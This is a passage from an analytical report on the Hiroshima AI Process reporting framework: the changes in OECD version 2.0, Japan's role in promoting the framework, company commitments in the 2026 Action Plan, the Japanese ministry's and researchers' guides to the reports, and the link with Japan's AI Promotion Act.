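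Ema and colleagues would leave external audits to mechanisms outside the framework, while Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose audits in their reports. These positions are compatible, since a company could hire an auditor independently and then report the result. Readers would learn which statements the auditor had checked, and nobody would need to rank the companies.

### What version 2.0 changes

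The OECD (2026) designed version 2.0 to extend the framework beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium-sized companies. The new version keeps the seven sections but changes some questions and combines multiple choice with free text, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

The new form also distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It covers agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and lets participants refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. The OECD tested this version with organisations from seven countries.

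Several of these changes address complaints about the first cycle. Questions tailored to a company's role should reduce confusion about which perspective to write from, and multiple-choice answers should be easier to compare, though they may also be shallower. Two companies could select the same answer on red teaming even if one had 100 outside testers and the other a few employees, and readers would see the difference only if the companies explained it in the free text.

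Bogen and colleagues suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else. The OECD chose to simplify the main framework. Readers can now search the OECD's collection by keyword, country or reporting period, but the site does not list the company size and type filters that Bogen and colleagues requested.

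Version 2.0 does not add checks on the substance of reports. Its launch announcement does not mention a requirement to disclose audits, provide test results or separate current practices from plans. Reports under the new version may therefore be easier to compare, but not necessarily easier for outsiders to verify.

The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be in its next analytical review to report by 1 September 2026. SoftBank missed that deadline. The OECD has also begun a series of blog posts on the new reports, starting with *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*.

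## What part has Japan played in promoting the framework, and how does its government read the reports?

After its G7 presidency ended in December 2023, Japan built support for the process among governments and companies and encouraged them to use the reporting framework. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which leads this work, also published a long guide to the answers from the first reporting cycle. The guide describes common practice and does not assess Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI or SoftBank. Japanese companies are the largest national group of participants, but their number is not evidence of the quality of their reports.

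### The Friends Group and the Partners Community

Japan launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the process, in May 2024. It had 56 member countries and regions in May 2025, according to *HAIP報告枠組みの全体概要と参加企業へのインタビュー結果報告* (Ema, 2025), a set of slides by one of the researchers who interviewed the companies. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, but reports had come from only nine countries, so most member governments had no company on the OECD's list.

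The Partners Community, for companies and other organisations, followed in February 2025 at the Friends Group's first meeting in Tokyo. The community began with 16 organisations and had 38 by March 2026, according to CAIDP, which is a member. Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank belong, as do OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. MIC announced Anthropic's membership only in October 2025, six months after the company filed its report.

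The second meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026) counts 190 attendees from 34 of the 66 Friends Group members, 32 of the 38 partner organisations and Brazil, an observer. The OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0 at the meeting. Japan's interest is partly economic. Prime Minister Takaichi wrote in a message to the delegates that she had made AI a cornerstone of the national growth strategy (Takaichi, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

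### What companies promised in the 2026 Action Plan

The meeting ended with an Action Plan that lists what the Friends Group's members and partners will do voluntarily over the following year (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). MIC, the OECD and Thailand's foreign ministry are to run workshops on the reporting framework and the OECD's AI principles. The companies' tasks mostly involve sharing information.

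| Company | Task | Details in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Share information on AI governance online | Research on risk assessment and secure AI design |
| KDDI | Share information on AI governance online | A website on AI security that already exists |
| NTT | Seminars on governance; examples of AI use | Lessons from governing AI across nearly 1,000 group companies |
| Rakuten | Seminars on governance | None |
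| NEC and SoftBank | None | None |
| Anthropic | Seminars; governance information online; examples of AI use | Its Transparency Hub, economic index and scaling policy |
| Google | Seminars; governance information online; examples of AI use | Model cards and AI for social problems |
| Microsoft | Seminars; governance information online; examples of AI use; training for future AI talent | Its governance practices and training courses |
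| OpenAI | Examples of AI use | None |

These commitments are modest. KDDI's is a site it had already built and keeps updating, and Fujitsu will publish its results "as appropriate" but gives no date. Some other partners were more specific. SaferAI, a European non-profit, promised a workshop on modelling large-scale risks in the first half of 2026, and Adobe proposed a seminar on content credentials in the second half.

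NEC had an exhibition at the meeting but took on no task. Anthropic states in the plan that it reports on its scaling policy through the framework, although in its 2025 report it mostly referred readers to its own website. The plan does not commit any company to writing a fuller report or having one checked.

### Why Japanese companies are the largest group

Nine of the 25 organisations that had reported by May 2026 were Japanese and seven were American. The explanations for Japan's high share come from companies that took part and people who promoted the framework. These explanations cannot show why other Japanese firms did not take part, so any account of the causes is partly inference.

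The best evidence of government influence comes from NEC. At a Tokyo event in November 2025, its representative Miho Naganuma said NEC joined partly because Japanese officials were so involved in the framework that it would probably match future Japanese policy, and NEC wanted industry's views included from the design stage. She also cited interoperability, since a global company needs a common language to explain its practices in different countries. The University of Tokyo's report on the event, *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2025), also records Ema's suggestion that being featured on MIC's website could attract companies.

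None of the eight company speakers described pressure from a ministry, but ministries supported the event, so the speakers had little reason to mention any.

NEC and NTT also helped shape the questionnaire, which may explain why they took part but not why the other seven Japanese companies did. Contributing to the design did not reliably lead to a report, as nine of the 17 contributors that Ema and colleagues list did not file one in the first cycle.

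The companies' other stated motives were reputation and internal order. SoftBank's Shinichi Kudo said the company wanted to spread safer practices among its own staff as well as outside. In the Japanese handbook by Ema and colleagues, KDDI says it aimed to win outsiders' trust and take stock of its own work. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer, writes in the same handbook that the report helped its sales staff explain AI governance to customers. NTT's Muneki Nemoto told the Tokyo event that enquiries from institutional investors had increased. American companies could have had most of these motives too, so these motives do not explain why Japan in particular did so well.

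ABEJA was one of the two Japanese companies that joined in November 2025. Its representative, Naohiro Furukawa, said an invitation from Ema had prompted the company to take part.

KDDI also reduced the work of reporting. Its coordinator, Koichi Takagi, replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and put the questions to generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. According to the handbook, the tools drafted answers from public information in seconds, and staff then checked and adjusted them. This would have helped with English, which Yoichi Iida, an adviser to MIC, called a considerable burden for Japanese companies. But a draft based only on public information is unlikely to contain anything new to readers, which may be one reason why KDDI's report relies so much on links.

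Seven Japanese companies had pledged to report by the day the framework opened in February 2025. Parliament passed the AI law that May and the handbook came out in November, so neither can have caused those pledges, although companies already knew that the government was working on legislation. Japan's G7 presidency is not a sufficient explanation on its own, since Italy also held the presidency and no Italian organisation reported. The most likely explanation is that Japanese companies expected the framework to matter in Japan and that local officials and academics kept encouraging them.

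### How MIC reads the answers

MIC published its guide in June 2026 for organisations new to the framework. In it, MIC translates each of the 39 questions in version 1.0 into Japanese and explains its purpose. For most questions, MIC also describes how participants tended to answer and lists points that a newcomer might include. Version 2.0 had replaced the version 1.0 questionnaire a few days earlier, so readers have to adapt the advice to questions that are partly different.

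MIC found that many participants set thresholds between risk levels, using their own scorecards or existing laws. Its sample scale of prohibited, high, medium and low risk matches SoftBank's four levels. SoftBank may well be the source, but MIC does not name it.

MIC observes that many organisations tested their systems before release with adversarial exercises such as red teaming. It suggests that newcomers describe their methods and explain whether their own staff or outside bodies ran the tests. It does not suggest giving results or the score at which a system would fail, so companies could follow this advice closely and still leave out what outsiders most need to judge a test.

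MIC suggests that companies explain how they log incidents, decide which are urgent, pass them up the organisation, analyse the causes and close each case. It also wants records that someone could verify later. KDDI's brief 2025 answer would fall well short of this. On insider threat detection, MIC suggests mentioning monitoring tools and audit logs, so SoftBank's answer, "We have one", would also fall well short.

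The guide lists all 25 participants but never links a company to a particular answer. It comes closest when it describes information sharing among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the guide's glossary says was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Japanese company receives similar recognition.

MIC does not openly criticise any answer either. Its least favourable remarks are that some participants used no outside bodies to assess risk, that few reported sharing their evaluations with civil society groups, and that the amount of detail about training data varied. It gives no figures for these findings, so readers cannot tell whether "many" means 13 companies or 20, or whether Japanese companies differed from the rest. MIC also drew on the OECD's 2025 paper for most questions, so the guide is not a fully independent reading of the reports.

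This gentle approach presents the reports more favourably than other readers did. MIC writes, for example, that many organisations combine measures such as bias scores and false positive rates with expert judgement, while Bogen and colleagues found that participants rarely disclosed such figures. Both can be true, because a company can use a measure without publishing the result. But someone who read only MIC's guide would not learn how rarely the results were published.

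The guide's purpose probably explains much of this. MIC wants more organisations to take part, and by the time version 2.0 launched, 57 had said they would join it. Public criticism of the first volunteers might have put others off.

### What the researchers' handbook adds

The handbook by Ema and colleagues, published in November 2025, is also meant to help newcomers but is stricter on several points. It advises companies to summarise the documents they link to, which Anthropic largely failed to do in 2025. It also recommends that they state in each annual update what has improved, and that they separate what they have done from what they are considering or have not started. Separating these would fix one of the main faults Bogen and colleagues found, which was that most participants blurred current practice and future plans.

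Ema and colleagues also note that, at the time, the OECD's site stopped showing a company's old report once the company filed a new one. They propose keeping earlier versions and highlighting changes. Otherwise, a company could drop an awkward admission and few readers would notice.

The handbook comes with a worksheet of sample answers adapted from the April 2025 reports. The worksheet should save newcomers time, but companies that copy it too closely will produce reports that sound alike. Employees of Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank gave feedback on the handbook and MIC assisted with it, so the handbook is not an outside assessment of the companies.

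### The link with Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The four companies had already filed their reports in April. The law has no penalties, but Ema notes in her slides that companies need to cooperate when the government collects information or investigates.

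Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study AI trends, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and use what it learns to guide and advise companies. If officials asked a company how it manages risk, an up-to-date report would provide some of the answers, but officials might well want more detail than Fujitsu or KDDI has published.

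The handbook goes further, saying that Article 13 and other provisions make businesses responsible for transparency and accountability. But the government's outline of the law, which Ema quotes in her slides, places the Article 13 duty on the state. The handbook also says the government intends to align its guidelines with the Hiroshima process. If it does, the framework's questions could shape what Japanese companies disclose, even without a legal duty to answer them.

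This is the basis for Ema's suggestion in July 2025 that the framework could in effect become Japan's standard for AI disclosure, though she said at the November event that filing a report does not by itself satisfy the law. NEC's reasons for joining make her suggestion plausible, but only nine Japanese organisations reported in the first cycle. A common questionnaire would also add little detail to the reports if companies could keep answering questions in one sentence.

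In June 2025 CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step towards accountability, but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged G7 leaders to turn the process's principles into enforceable rules. Japan's law does not do this, since it sets no penalty for companies that file a vague report or none at all.

### Does Japan lead in AI governance disclosure?

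In its report on the November event, the University of Tokyo claims that Japan leads internationally in disclosing how organisations govern AI, citing the fact that Japan has the most participating companies. Japan did have the most, and it also started the process and did much to spread it.

Participation is a weak measure of disclosure, however, because a company counts as one participant whether it explains its tests or only says it runs them. OpenAI and Google disclosed more than the four Japanese companies about their testing and their labelling of AI-generated content. At the same event, Fujitsu's Momoko Hosono called her company's report highly transparent, yet the report does not mention the Takane model. SoftBank's risk levels are a better example of Japanese leadership, but they are only one good answer, which is too little evidence for a claim about the whole country.

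One speaker, Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, was uneasy that places with weaker technology, such as the EU and Japan, were leading on rules while large technology companies kept their technical advantage. He warned that there is no guarantee the company that ends up dominant will follow the rules. Even so, he wanted Japan to take a leading role in writing them.

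The claim also suits the event's supporters, which included MIC, the Cabinet Office and the government's AI Safety Institute. Takahiro Sumitomo of the Cabinet Office told the audience that taking the lead in AI governance was one of the four basic principles of Japan's national AI plan. Ema, who organised the event, also advises the institute, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), and Sumitomo thanked her for her central role in the government's expert panels. These ties make her team less independent of the government than its university affiliations suggest, though they do not discredit her research, which reported many complaints about the framework.

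MIC has the clearest conflict of roles, because it both recruits companies to the framework and tells the public what their reports contain. Its adviser, Iida, also chairs the OECD's digital policy committee. MIC's guide is a useful source on what companies typically wrote, but the ministry has little incentive to identify those that reported too little.
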